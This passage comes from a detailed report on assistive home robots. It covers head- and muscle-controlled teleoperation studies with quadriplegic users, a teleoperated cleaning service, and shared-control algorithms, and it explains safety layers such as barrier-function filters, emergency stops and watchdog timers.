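- **Wrist:** nodding opened and closed the gripper, and turning his head rotated the wrist.

Two other modes let Evans steer a computer cursor or move his head without affecting the robot. He switched modes with single, double, triple and long clicks, and the laptop announced each change aloud. Head movements of less than 10 degrees didn't move the robot. Between 10 and 35 degrees, larger movements moved it faster. Evans valued this continuous control, which made small adjustments easier than on the web pages he had used before.

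Every day he repeated one long task: moving a blanket below his knees, picking up a tissue, wiping his face and throwing the tissue away. On the seventh day it took him 7 minutes and 46 seconds less than on the first, a 47% reduction. That works out to a drop from about 16 and a half minutes to a little under nine. Scratching an itch became 40% faster, but by the same calculation it still took more than five minutes.

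Padmanabha and colleagues report that Evans completed all 17 planned tasks. They list only eight different tasks, so the 17 apparently include repetitions. In four of the 17, a researcher had to step in to reset the robot or the objects around it after a serious error. Evans needed no resets after the third day, and said that "all controls become reflexive after a few days". His ratings of mental demand also fell, from 6 out of 7 at the start to 2 at the end.

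He was less impressed by the speed, and his ratings of whether the tasks took a reasonable time were neutral on average. Yet he said he would "definitely" use the robot to scratch itches rather than rely on a caregiver, and would be happy to have it beside him all day. Five minutes is a long time to scratch an itch, but a person who cannot do it alone may otherwise have to wait for help.

The robot also moved when Evans hadn't intended it to. A spasm could cause this, and so could looking around the room if he forgot to deactivate the controls. Sometimes the sensor's readings drifted, especially when his legs shook in the wheelchair, and he couldn't tell until the robot moved by itself. He learned to deactivate the controls quickly and reset the sensor.

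Evans improved at direct teleoperation over a week, but he had taken part in many earlier robot studies, so a newcomer might learn more slowly. He still wanted to do less direct teleoperation, and named the lack of autonomous routines as the device's greatest limitation. The one exception was an assisted mode for grasping, which is a form of shared control.

### Twelve days with muscle signals

Yang and colleagues worked with a 39-year-old man who had lived with quadriplegia for 19 years and had never had a robot in his home. He wore the muscle-sensing sleeves, each with 128 electrodes, to control a Stretch 3. The researchers spent five days adapting the system to him, then tested it for seven days without changing the basic controls.

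At first the software tried to distinguish five gestures on each arm, including rest. This worked much worse on the right arm, where his muscle signals were weaker or less consistent. The researchers cut the right arm to three gestures, which raised its average accuracy to 98%. With four active gestures on the left and two on the right, he had six commands available at a time. Moving eight degrees of freedom in both directions takes 16 commands, so he needed at least three modes, and the researchers gave him three.

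The system trades speed for fewer false commands. The software makes a new prediction every 40 milliseconds but sends a command only when at least 6 of the last 11 predictions agree, which takes about 240 to 440 milliseconds. This requirement cut the false positive rate from 4.2% to 0.1% on the left arm and from 8.3% to 0.5% on the right.

If relaxing the arm takes as long to register as starting a gesture, the robot in the earlier example would travel another 7 to 13 centimeters before it received the command to stop. An interface can therefore cause as much delay as an internet connection, even when the operator is in the same room. The researchers did make short movements slower by having the robot speed up only after the user had held a command for more than three seconds.

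During the 12 days he performed 11 different tasks, which took about 2 to 12.5 minutes each. He drank from a cup, put a lid on it, wiped a table and, at his own suggestion, had the robot hold a tablet in front of his aquarium so that he could take photographs. Under direct teleoperation, the time he needed to fetch the cup and drink fell by about 33 seconds a day over the final week. His only unassisted attempt to reach and pick up an energy drink in the kitchen took more than 12 minutes.

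He gained speed without years of experience with robots, but the equipment needed a lot of attention. The classifier needed about 30 minutes of training each day, and Yang and colleagues typically retrained it twice a day because a sleeve had shifted or the contact with the skin had changed. They could manage some of these problems because they stayed nearby. A resident would need someone to put on the sleeves and, at least for now, to notice when the signals deteriorated.

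Each study followed one person in their own home. The studies show that someone with very limited movement can learn to do useful work with a robot, but not how many people could do so or whether they would still want to use the robot after a month.

### Keith Platt's protein shake

Platt's experience covers a longer period than either study but is documented in much less detail. He became quadriplegic in 2021 and can control only parts of his shoulders, his neck and his head. He began working with Hello Robot in 2024, later invested in the company, and now sits on its board. An occupational therapist at the company helps him and other users with similar conditions.

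He normally needs another person's help with his breakfast shake. An early attempt alone took him almost two hours. He says in *Is Silicon Valley ready to put robots in people's homes?* that he later needed only a few minutes to drink the whole shake and put it back on the counter.

That is a much larger improvement than Evans achieved in a week. Platt doesn't say how many attempts it took, and practice may not explain all of it. Better placement of the glass, a more suitable straw or an app update could also have saved time. He also had a reason to continue that task times don't measure. He described depending on others as physically and emotionally difficult, and said that even putting on his own reading glasses makes a large difference.

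Platt's experience is good evidence of what direct control of the arm can achieve. Stretch can drive between rooms by itself, but Platt controls the arm, which is the hardest part.

### Cleaning by remote control

Residents like Platt steer the robot so they can do things for themselves. Tau Robotics, the San Francisco company whose cleaning service Frandino reported on, sells direct teleoperation to people who would rather not do their own cleaning. Its operators sit in a central location and wear virtual reality goggles. The robots are humanoids about four and a half feet tall, with claws for hands, and each costs $50,000 to make.

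Tau began offering cleanings to selected applicants in July 2026 for $30 an hour (ABC News, *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). By November it was charging $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots, or $100 for a single visit, according to *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (Newsroom America, 2026). In December, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots* (Maxam, 2026) still gave the price as $30 an hour and reported that the company usually sends two robots. These figures agree if the hourly price is for one robot and a weekly visit lasts an hour. Such a visit would occupy two operators, because each robot is operated by a person.

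The software does more of the work in some chores than in others. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) that people mostly decided where the robot should vacuum and that it didn't know how to walk upstairs. By November, his co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said it could vacuum and mop without human help. An operator still had to perform the motions for making beds and folding laundry while sensors transmitted them to the robot. The operator decides when the robot works alone, so a single cleaning can alternate between direct teleoperation and supervised autonomy.

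A reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a cleaning without at first identifying as a journalist. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. Weinzierl said the robot stalled because heat had shut down the operator's equipment. The second visit went better. The robot cleaned thoroughly but slowly, and it left taps dripping and knocked things over.

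The first visit shows two ways a remote operator can be unable to help. First, a robot can lose its operator, as when an overheated device in one building stopped a robot in another. The safety layer has to handle what the robot does then. The second problem, on the stairs, was balance. A person in goggles can show a humanoid how to move its arms but cannot easily balance for it, so even a directly teleoperated humanoid depends on software to stay upright.

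Newsroom America reports only a couple of hundred cleanings by early November. Tau wants to reach 1,000 a week in San Francisco by 2027 and to phase out its operators around 2028 or 2029. It uses recordings of the cleanings to train the software that would replace the operators.

### When the operator is the only judge of danger

Tau also relies on its operators to keep people safe. They watch for anyone who gets too close and can put the robot into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look and may thrash as they try to get up after a fall. He said he wouldn't want one near a baby or a child.

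An operator can prevent an accident only if they notice the danger, and their view is often poor. Flat images make depth hard to judge. The man in the muscle-signal study had trouble telling how far the gripper was from nearby objects until the researchers added a view from the robot's wrist and a wide-angle view. A remote worker may not see a child behind the robot. An operator in the same room may also miss a danger if they steer with their head, because they cannot freely turn to look at what the robot is about to hit.

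Even an operator who sees the danger may be unable to stop the robot in time. Delay is one reason, and another is that residents often use the same part of the body to steer and to send the stop command. If a spasm turns Evans's head and starts the robot moving, he has to regain control of his head or click with his thumb before he can stop it. The user of the muscle-signal system had a second option, which was to deactivate the gestures by voice.

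The person controlling the robot can also become too tired to pay attention. On one day of the muscle-signal study, the participant said he hadn't slept the night before, and he appeared to miss several prompts to make a gesture. Direct teleoperation gives a tired person no easy way to do less, because the robot makes no progress without new commands. A resident who is alone with the robot also can't hand over to someone else, as a company's remote operators can when shifts change.

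In that study, a laser sensor slowed the base near obstacles, but nothing comparable protected against collisions with the arm. The man watched the arm through the cameras and once steered it into his own torso by mistake. It didn't injure him. Stretch is light, and its motors stop when they meet too much resistance. A researcher was also close enough to press the stop button on the robot's head, a safeguard missing when someone uses the robot alone, as Platt did with his shake.

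## Shared control: person and software steer together

Shared control lets a person steer roughly while software supplies some of the precision. This could spare someone like Evans many of the small movements and mode switches that make direct teleoperation slow.

Many times a second, the software estimates what the person is trying to do and decides how strongly to help. A filter that only prevents collisions can skip the estimate, but software can't line up the gripper with the right cup until it has some idea which cup the person wants.

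Many systems infer the goal from the way the person steers instead of having the person name it. They do this because, as Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, some goals are hard to specify precisely, such as where to set down an object or how big a bite of food to cut.

### Guessing the goal

Suppose a cup stands to the left of a vase, and the software considers them equally likely targets. When the person pushes the joystick to the left, the software can update its estimate with Bayes' rule:

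p(goal | inputs) = p(inputs | goal) · p(goal) / Σ p(inputs | g) · p(g)

Here p(goal) is the probability of the goal before the push, p(inputs | goal) is the probability of the push if the person has that goal, and the sum runs over every possible goal g. If the push is three times as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who doesn't, the cup's probability rises from 50% to 75%. A second such push raises it to 90%.

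Javdani and colleagues estimate how likely an input is by assuming that people steer efficiently but not perfectly. In their model, an input becomes exponentially less likely the more effort it would waste on the way to a given goal. A sharp push to the left wastes little effort for someone reaching for the cup and much more for someone reaching for the vase.

The model also assumes that the person has one fixed goal and steers as if the software weren't helping. A resident who decides halfway that they want the vase instead violates the first assumption, and anyone who gets used to the help may violate the second.

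### Blending two commands

Blending is one of the most common forms of shared control. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out a general version in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), based on the weighted sum introduced earlier. The software's share, α, typically rises with its confidence in the guess. According to Javdani and colleagues, Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments measured this confidence by distance:

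confidence = max(0, 1 − d / D)

In this formula, d is the distance from the gripper to the nearest target, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 30 centimeters and the nearest cup is 12 centimeters away, confidence is 0.6.

Suppose α is also 0.6. The person commands (10, 0), which means 10 centimeters per second forward and no sideways movement. The software commands (6, 8), toward a cup ahead and to the left. Both commands have a speed of 10 centimeters per second, and the robot combines them:

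0.4 · (10, 0) + 0.6 · (6, 8) = (7.6, 4.8)

If the person wants that cup, the software has saved them a correction. If they want something straight ahead, they must command (16, −12) to keep moving straight at the original speed. That command is 20 centimeters per second, twice the original speed, and is impossible if the joystick has a maximum of 10. Even with the stick pushed all the way to the right, the gripper drifts left at 0.8 centimeters per second.

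Letting go of the joystick doesn't stop the robot either. The weighted sum is then (3.6, 4.8), so the gripper continues toward the wrong cup at 6 centimeters per second. A designer could make the robot stop whenever the input stops, or limit α. With α at 0.5, the person in this example could still steer straight ahead, though only at 6 centimeters per second. Above 0.5, software that can command the same top speed as the person can always outweigh the person's input.

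Measuring confidence by distance is also risky on a crowded table. If the gripper passes close to a vase on its way to a cup, the vase becomes the nearest target, and the software may start steering toward it.

Blending can also fail when both commands are good. If a glass stands in the way, the person may steer around its left side while the software steers around its right. Averaging the two commands sends the robot straight into the glass. Javdani and colleagues credit this objection to Trautman (2015) and trace the problem to combining two independent decisions without checking the resulting movement.

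### Helping before the goal is clear

Software that waits until it is confident may offer no help during the hardest part of a task. When Javdani and colleagues tested blending on a feeding task, the software took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the required confidence and helped for only 31% of the time.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed a method that doesn't have to settle on one goal. It considers all the possible goals and picks the movement with the lowest expected cost:

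Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

Here b(g) is the current probability of goal g. Q_g is the expected cost of reaching that goal from the robot's position x if the person commands u and the software adds movement a. The software chooses the a that minimizes the sum.

Suppose the cup and the vase are both 30 centimeters ahead of the gripper, with the cup 10 centimeters to the left and the vase 10 centimeters to the right. The software chooses the move that leaves the shortest expected distance to the object the person wants. Moving 10 centimeters straight ahead leaves the gripper 22.4 centimeters from each object. Moving 10 centimeters directly toward the cup leaves it 21.6 centimeters from the cup and 24.4 from the vase. If the person is equally likely to want either object, that averages 23.0 centimeters, so moving straight ahead is better. If the probability that the person wants the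 cup is 90%, the expected distance after moving toward it falls to 21.9 centimeters, which makes that the better move.

An exact solution would take too long to compute while the robot is moving. Hindsight optimization approximates it by assuming that the software will learn the true goal immediately after the next movement, which makes the calculation fast enough to repeat 50 times a second. The assumption also means that the robot never makes a detour just to find out what the person wants, which they could find frustrating.

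Unlike blending, this method doesn't scale down the person's command. It carries out the command in full and adds the software's movement to it.

### Faster, but with less sense of control

Javdani and colleagues compared the two methods in two experiments. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used a pair of joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimization, they finished significantly faster and moved the joysticks less.

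Participants leaned toward blending when asked which system they preferred. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 on a seven-point scale and hindsight optimization 4.1. With only ten participants, neither difference was statistically significant, but they felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant recognized that hindsight optimization was faster but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

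In the second, harder experiment, 23 able-bodied people used a Kinova arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. They controlled the arm with a joystick, two degrees of freedom at a time. The robot then speared the bite and served it automatically. Participants tried direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimization, and full autonomy, in which the software also chose the bite.

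Hindsight optimization beat both blending and direct teleoperation on success rate, time and mode switches. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never switched modes while using hindsight optimization. Participants again felt less in control with it than with blending, but this time they liked it more and ranked it higher.

The timing of the help may explain the reversal. The hardest part of the task, turning the fork to point downward, came at the beginning, before the blending software had identified which bite the person wanted. Hindsight optimization could turn the fork immediately because every bite required it. The first experiment had no comparable obstacle, so participants gave up some control for a smaller benefit. But the two experiments differed in their participants and equipment, so other explanations are possible.

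Full autonomy was the fastest method in the feeding task, but participants tended to prefer direct teleoperation. One participant complained that full autonomy "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

### Learning what a joystick should do

Software can also help without naming a goal. Dylan Losey and colleagues describe one approach in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2022). They train software on demonstrations so that a simple joystick can command coordinated movements of the whole arm:

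a = φ(z, s)

Here z is the joystick input, often just two numbers, s is the current situation, and a is the resulting movement of all the joints. The function φ is learned from the demonstrations. Pushing the stick forward might move an empty gripper toward a cup, and the same push might tilt the cup once the gripper is holding it above a bowl, so the person no longer has to switch between modes for reaching and turning.

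In exchange, the person has to learn controls whose effect depends on the situation. Two inputs also can't produce every movement of a seven-joint arm, so some movements are impossible unless the person can switch back to direct teleoperation. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods trained for specific tasks struggle with new intentions unless developers retrain them.

Diffusion offers another way to use demonstrations. Image generators use it to turn random noise into a picture, and Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, use it to correct a person's commands. Their software first adds noise to the command:

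noisy command = √c · u_human + √(1 − c) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and c falls from 1 toward 0 as the software adds more noise. The software then removes the noise step by step, and each step moves the command closer to those in the demonstrations. A little noise blurs small errors but preserves the general direction of the person's command. If the software adds too much, the command is lost and the software produces a plausible movement of its own.

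A setting called γ determines how far this process goes, from 0, where the software leaves the operator's command unchanged, to 1, where it ignores the command. In simulations with artificial operators, success rose with γ and then fell. In one simple task, the operator always wanted to reach the goal on the left. A moderate γ helped, but when γ was close to 1 the robot went left and right about equally often, because the demonstrations included both.

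Yoneda and colleagues also tested the method with people. In a simulated moon landing, 17 participants succeeded in 1.8% of attempts without help and 32.4% with it. Another 14 used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts. With help, their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and they needed about a third fewer steps. Skilled operators may gain less. In a simulated block-pushing task, help reduced an expert program's success rate from 99% to 94.7%.

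The method works only if the demonstrations include what the person wants to do. If people only put bowls on tables in the demonstrations, the software may pull the arm upward when a resident tries to put one on the floor for the cat.

### Steering a general-purpose robot model

Demonstrations from many robots and tasks can reduce this limitation. Vision-language-action models are large AI models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines one with a joystick, without further training the model. The person says what to do, and the robot reaches for the object by itself. When it is about to grasp or release something, the system alerts the person to steer.

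During this phase the software uses Bayes' rule again, this time to choose a movement:

p(movement | command) ∝ p(command | movement) · p(movement)

The model supplies p(movement), which is high for movements that suit the scene and the instruction. The joystick supplies p(command | movement), which is high for movements close to the person's command. A designer can give the person more authority by treating the joystick as a more precise measurement of what they want. If the model gives several different movements a high probability, the software can favor the one that fits the command, which avoids some of the trouble with averaging. When participants used the arm to put a grape in a drawer, the arm's path was significantly shorter than with linear blending.

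In the main study, 17 novices rearranged objects on a table in tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. The model completed only 13.7% of the work by itself. With joystick help it completed 91.3%, slightly below the 96.3% that participants achieved by direct teleoperation. The combined system was also a little slower, at 325 seconds against 306, but participants spent only 56.5% of that time, or about 183 seconds, steering or speaking.

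Participants found the combined system easier and less tiring than direct teleoperation, but they trusted it less and rated it lower on doing what they wanted. People who were slow with the joystick benefited most. This suggests that residents with limited movement might too, but all the participants were able-bodied.

### Recognizing goals from camera images

Liu and colleagues' Casper system uses a vision-language model to guess the person's goal. If the person is moving a jar of pasta and the gripper is closer to a laptop than to a cooking pot, a model that has learned what people do with pasta still picks the pot, whereas a method based only on distance would pick the laptop.

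Casper lists actions that make sense in the scene, such as pouring the pasta into the pot. It then compares them with recent camera images and the gripper's path while the person continues to steer. It runs several copies of the model on the same question in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of their answers match. The person presses a key to accept or reject the suggestion. If they accept, the robot carries out the action by itself.

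Casper infers what the person wants from their joystick input. Once the person agrees, it switches from shared control to supervised autonomy and does not need the joystick again until the next step.

Thirteen able-bodied people tested Casper on a mobile manipulator, with tasks that included sorting toys and going through a door. With it, they succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% under direct teleoperation, and finished in 219 seconds instead of 256. With two older methods of guessing the target, they succeeded only 40.3% and 45% of the time. One of these methods relied on the distance to the target, as the assisted grasping mode in Evans's home did. Help based on poor guesses therefore led to less success than direct teleoperation, even though Liu and colleagues gave both methods Casper's choice of action, so that they had to guess only the target.

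The copies can all agree on a wrong guess because they share the same training. Requiring agreement still reduced false predictions in tests, partly because it made Casper wait for more evidence.

Casper can only choose from a fixed list of skills, but a newer system can describe a wider range of goals. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer both the operator's current action and its purpose. Picking up an apple, for example, doesn't reveal whether the operator wants to put it on a plate or in a basket. The model describes the purpose in ordinary language, and once the operator approves the description, a vision-language-action model uses it as an instruction.

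In five tabletop tasks, the new model reduced the time people spent steering by 34.6% compared with GPT-4o and 39.8% compared with GPT-5.6 Luna. It took about 0.7 seconds to make each guess, while the other two took 1.9 to 3.5 seconds, by which time a short movement could be over. But the robot moved more slowly than a skilled operator, so tasks didn't always finish sooner when people steered less. Jia and colleagues caution that the model still makes mistakes and can't reliably indicate when to trust it.

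### One operator at home

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories with able-bodied participants. In *Beyond Cybathlon*, Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot with an arm in the home of a person who needs such a robot. Their only participant, Samuel Kunz, uses a powered wheelchair and had trained with the robot for about 40 hours. He steered it with a mouth-operated joystick.

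Kunz told the robot what he wanted, and it autonomously found a suitable object and walked to it. He then took over to handle the object. The robot was always either fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, so this was mode-switching rather than shared control.

Kunz attempted five such tasks three times each, including fetching a drink and warming up food, and completed 13 of the 15 runs. In one failed run the robot misheard him and went to the wrong object, and in the other it couldn't calculate where to go. He also performed two tasks entirely by teleoperation, three times each, and completed all six runs. In one task he poured a glass of water and inserted a straw, and in the other he plugged in his wheelchair.

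After each run, he rated the experience from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). The table shows his median ratings, averaged across the tasks in each group.

| Question | Shared autonomy (5 tasks) | Teleoperation only (2 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Effort | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Frustration | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Ease of use | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of errors | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Reasonable time | 1.8 | 2.5 |
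| Robot (1) or human help (7) | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Scheidemann and colleagues conclude that automating the walking reduced Kunz's mental load. That is plausible, but Kunz never did the same task both with and without automated walking, and some tasks were more demanding than others. Plugging in a wheelchair, for example, takes more precision than fetching an apple. The ratings for frustration and ease of use were worse when the walking was automated, which the researchers link to trouble with speech recognition.

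The preference score compares the robot with human help, not the two ways of controlling the robot. Kunz slightly preferred the robot for the shared-autonomy tasks and had no preference for the others.

The Cybathlon, a competition for assistive technology, provides better evidence that automation saved time. In a preliminary event, Kunz spent about 25% of his time repositioning the robot. After the team automated this and some simple pickups, he spent 7% of his time waiting for the robot to get into position, and his total time for the same four tasks fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 4 minutes 52 seconds. He also had more practice and a second robot by then, so automation may not account for all of the improvement.

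### Wrong guesses

A person using direct teleoperation can correct a mistake by steering the other way, but in shared control the software may keep pushing toward the wrong place. This happened in the feeding experiment when the camera system slightly misjudged where a bite was. Some participants tried to adjust the fork, but the software repeatedly moved it back.

Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting such conflicts and reducing the help. For example, the software could lower its share whenever the person has pushed against it for half a second. That would give the person back control without a separate button, which matters to someone who can make only a few movements. But a tremor or a spasm could also look like resistance, so the robot might withdraw its help when the person needs it.

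A general-purpose robot model can make mistakes that are harder to correct by steering. In one trial, Song and colleagues asked their robot to put a grape in a drawer. It opened the drawer but stayed there instead of going to the grape, so the user had to steer it away. They warn that small corrections can't reliably fix a serious misinterpretation of the task. Their method also assumes that the person's corrections resemble movements the model could plausibly generate. When they don't, Song and colleagues propose returning to direct teleoperation.

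### Help the person cannot see

A person can recognize a wrong guess sooner if they know what the software is trying to do, which the movement alone may not reveal. A robot arm sometimes has to move away from a cup before moving toward it because one of its joints has reached its limit. The person may mistake this for a wrong guess and steer against a useful movement.

*Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) describes a study that used augmented reality to show people the robot's inferred goal and planned path. Participants found the robot more predictable and were more willing to hand over control. That willingness is useful when the robot infers the right goal, but it doesn't show that people notice when the robot infers the wrong one. A better test would include deliberate mistakes and measure how quickly people catch them.

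Simpler signals could work in a home. Casper announces its suggestion aloud before it acts, and a robot could shine a light on the object it has chosen. Blending is harder to explain because α can change many times a second. A person who feels the gripper veer left may not know whether the software has chosen a new target or become more confident about the old one.

### Who caused the movement

If the gripper knocks over a glass, its path doesn't show whether the person or the software made the mistake. In the blending example, the robot moved at (7.6, 4.8), but a person steering alone could have commanded the same movement.

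Participants in the feeding experiment had trouble assigning blame too. Of the eight who failed in a fully autonomous trial, five criticized the algorithm. Under direct teleoperation, 19 failed at least once, but only two commented on their own performance. Others blamed the joystick or said the system seemed off. When they shared control, participants didn't blame the algorithm, even for its errors in lining up the fork. A company that relies on complaints to find faults could therefore miss those that occur during shared control.

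Software can also make an operator's mistake much more serious. In one Cybathlon run, Kunz took manual control before a robot had reached its position. This disabled the program that coordinated both robots, so he had to control them manually for the rest of the run. Scheidemann and colleagues call it a user error, but a different program could have tolerated an early takeover.

To investigate an accident, a company would need a record of the person's command, the software's command and the value of α at each moment. If a remote worker was operating the robot, the company would hold this record, and the resident might have no evidence except the damage, such as a broken glass.

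### Inputs that no longer reveal the goal

The more the software helps, the harder it may be to tell from a person's inputs what they want. In the blending example, someone who wants to go straight has to push hard to the right. Software that doesn't account for its own influence could infer that they want something on the right.

A related error can make a wrong guess reinforce itself. If the software moves the gripper toward a vase and then counts that movement as evidence that the person wants the vase, it becomes more confident and steers more strongly toward it. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by using only the person's inputs as evidence.

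That doesn't solve the problem of people changing how they steer. One participant in the grasping experiment relied mostly on the robot and never pushed the joystick in one of the three directions, because the robot always moved that way by itself. The software couldn't determine from the joystick input alone whether this person agreed with the movement or had stopped paying attention.

Some inputs are unintended. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) argues that software should respond to the action a person intended, even if they made a different one. For Evans, that could mean ignoring a head movement caused by a spasm. But the software would then have to decide which movements he meant as commands, and an unusually sudden one might be his attempt to stop the robot.

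These changes also affect training data, because a recording of shared control contains movements that the person and the software produced together. If a company trains its next model only on the final movements, the model partly learns from the earlier software's predictions, including wrong ones that the person was too slow or too tired to resist.

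## Safety layers: limits and stops that do not depend on the operator

A safety layer limits or stops the robot's movement regardless of who or what is controlling it, so it responds the same way to a resident's muscle spasm and an AI model's bad prediction. Unlike shared control, it only has to determine whether the next movement would be dangerous.

A light, slow robot that stands firmly on its wheels can do less harm when a sensor or program fails, so its safety layer has less to prevent.

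### Safety from the body

The energy that a moving robot brings to a collision is

E = ½ · m · v²

where m is its mass and v its speed. At top speed, the 24.5-kilogram Stretch 3 carries about 1.1 joules, as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 11 centimeters. The 46-kilogram Stretch 4, which is twice as fast, carries 8.3 joules, equivalent to dropping the same bag from 84 centimeters. Most of the increase comes from the speed, and capping Stretch 4 at its predecessor's 0.3 meters per second would bring it down to 2.1 joules.

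Edsinger, who sells Stretch, told Wessling that safety matters more as a robot gets "bigger, stronger, and faster". He still considers Stretch fundamentally safer than its competitors because of its physics.

As a last resort that needs no electronics, people can push a light robot away. IEEE Entrepreneurship noted in 2020 that a child could move the first Stretch. Hello Robot wants owners of the much heavier Stretch 4 to be able to press the stop button and push the robot aside. This helps a caregiver more than it helps a resident who cannot move their arms.

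Static stability also works without electronics. A statically stable robot stays upright when its motors lose power, while an actively balanced one has to keep moving its joints or wheels to avoid falling.

These measures do not make every task safe. A slow gripper can still trap a hand against a wall, where the force matters more than the speed. A robot carrying a knife or a pot of boiling water is dangerous at almost any weight.

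### Filtering the operator's command

Sensors allow a robot to slow down before it hits anything. One way to do this is a minimal-intervention filter, which changes the operator's command as little as possible:

minimize ‖u − u_human‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here u_human is the operator's command and u is the command the robot carries out. The margin h, called a control barrier function, is the robot's distance to a person minus the minimum distance it must keep, and dh/dt is the margin's rate of change. The constant γ sets how quickly the robot may use up the margin.

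Suppose a person stands 0.5 meters in front of the robot, the keep-out distance is 0.3 meters and γ is 1 per second. The margin is 0.2 meters, so it may shrink by at most 0.2 meters per second. If the operator commands 0.3 meters per second toward the person, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2. It would not change a command of 0.15 or any movement away from the person.

The limit tightens as the robot gets closer. At 0.4 meters from the person, the robot may approach at only 0.1 meters per second. If the operator keeps pushing the joystick forward, the margin shrinks exponentially:

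h(t) = h(0) · e^(−γt)

After one second the robot is about 37 centimeters from the person, and after three seconds about 31. In theory it never reaches 30. The operator feels the robot slow down smoothly instead of stopping abruptly.

If the person walks toward the robot at 0.5 meters per second, the margin would shrink too fast even if the robot stood still, so the filter makes the robot back away at 0.3 meters per second. This can be impossible if a wall is behind the robot, or dangerous if a second person is behind it, outside the sensors' coverage.

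The robot must also be able to brake as hard as the filter requires. When the robot is moving at the filter's speed limit, the required deceleration is γ times its speed. With the braking of 0.5 meters per second squared assumed in the earlier delay example, a robot moving at 0.6 meters per second can stay within the limit only if γ is no higher than about 0.83. A designer who chooses a higher γ to make the robot feel more responsive would be relying on harder braking than the robot can deliver.

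The filter runs on the robot, so it can act without waiting for an image to reach the remote operator or a command to come back. The operator's reaction time therefore doesn't add to the stopping distance, though the sensors and onboard computer still cause some delay.

### When the sensors miss someone

The filter protects only people the sensors detect. Suppose the sensors miss the person at 0.5 meters and detect only a wall 2 meters away. The filter then correctly calculates h from the distance to the wall, and the resulting margin of 1.7 meters would permit a speed of 1.7 meters per second. The operator's command of 0.3 meters per second passes unchanged, and the robot reaches the person in less than two seconds.

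A small measurement error is much less dangerous than failing to detect a person. If the sensors place someone 10 centimeters too far away, the robot slows down later and stops about 20 centimeters from them instead of 30. The keep-out distance can absorb an error of this size, but it can't protect someone the sensors miss. To guard against missed people, a designer can make the robot treat any space its sensors haven't recently covered as occupied. This is safer, but the robot then creeps around corners and past open doors, and its owner may be tempted to turn the protection off.

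Protecting only the base is also not enough, since the participant in the muscle-signal study could still steer the arm into his own torso. A complete filter needs a margin for every part of the arm and for whatever the gripper is holding, because an object such as a long spoon extends the robot's reach.

Some of the most valuable tasks require contact. A robot that kept 30 centimeters away from everyone could never scratch Evans's itch or wipe his face. For these tasks the designer has to let the gripper inside that distance and limit its speed and force instead, so the safety of the robot's body matters again.

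### Emergency stops, protective stops and lost connections

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button, while the robot triggers a protective stop itself, for example when a sensor detects someone too close or a motor meets unexpected resistance. The robot should also respond automatically if it loses its connection to a remote operator.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires an emergency stop to work in every operating mode and to stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. After the button is released, the machine must stay stopped until someone restarts it. The emergency stop must be a backup for other protective measures, not a substitute for them.

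Evans's experience suggests that people use this backup often. He told IEEE Spectrum that he and his caregivers have tested robots in his home for about 15 years. They first ask where the emergency stop is and how to activate it, and they use it "surprisingly often". He gave no count, and most of those robots were research machines. People may also press the button just to pause a robot that isn't about to hurt anyone. But if they often need it to prevent harm, the earlier layers are inadequate.

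The Machinery Regulation requires the stop control to be clearly visible and quickly accessible. A button on the robot's head meets this requirement for a caregiver standing beside it, but not for Evans. He needs a way to stop the robot without reaching for a button or relying on the sensor he steers with.

Designers often use a watchdog timer to stop the robot when the connection is lost. The operator's device might send a message every 50 milliseconds, and the robot would start braking if none arrived for 300 milliseconds. At 0.3 meters per second, it would travel 9 centimeters before the timer ran out and another 9 while braking at the rate assumed above. A shorter limit would reduce the first distance but cause more needless stops on an unreliable home network.

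Reconnecting is also risky. If the robot then carried out the last command it had received, it might drive into someone who had walked over to see what was wrong. Under the Machinery Regulation, neither the loss nor the return of a connection may lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding.

### Freezing and falling

According to Evans, an emergency stop makes a wheeled robot freeze but makes a two-legged robot collapse on whatever is under it, "including the patient". Kemp told IEEE Spectrum that the idea of humanoids in homes "freaks me out". Both men have a stake in a wheeled robot, but the physics supports their concern.

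A 30-kilogram humanoid, which is light for its kind, releases about 206 joules if it falls and its center of mass drops by 0.7 meters. That is roughly 25 times the energy of Stretch 4 at top speed. A person would not necessarily absorb all of it, but someone lying in bed may be unable to move out of the way.

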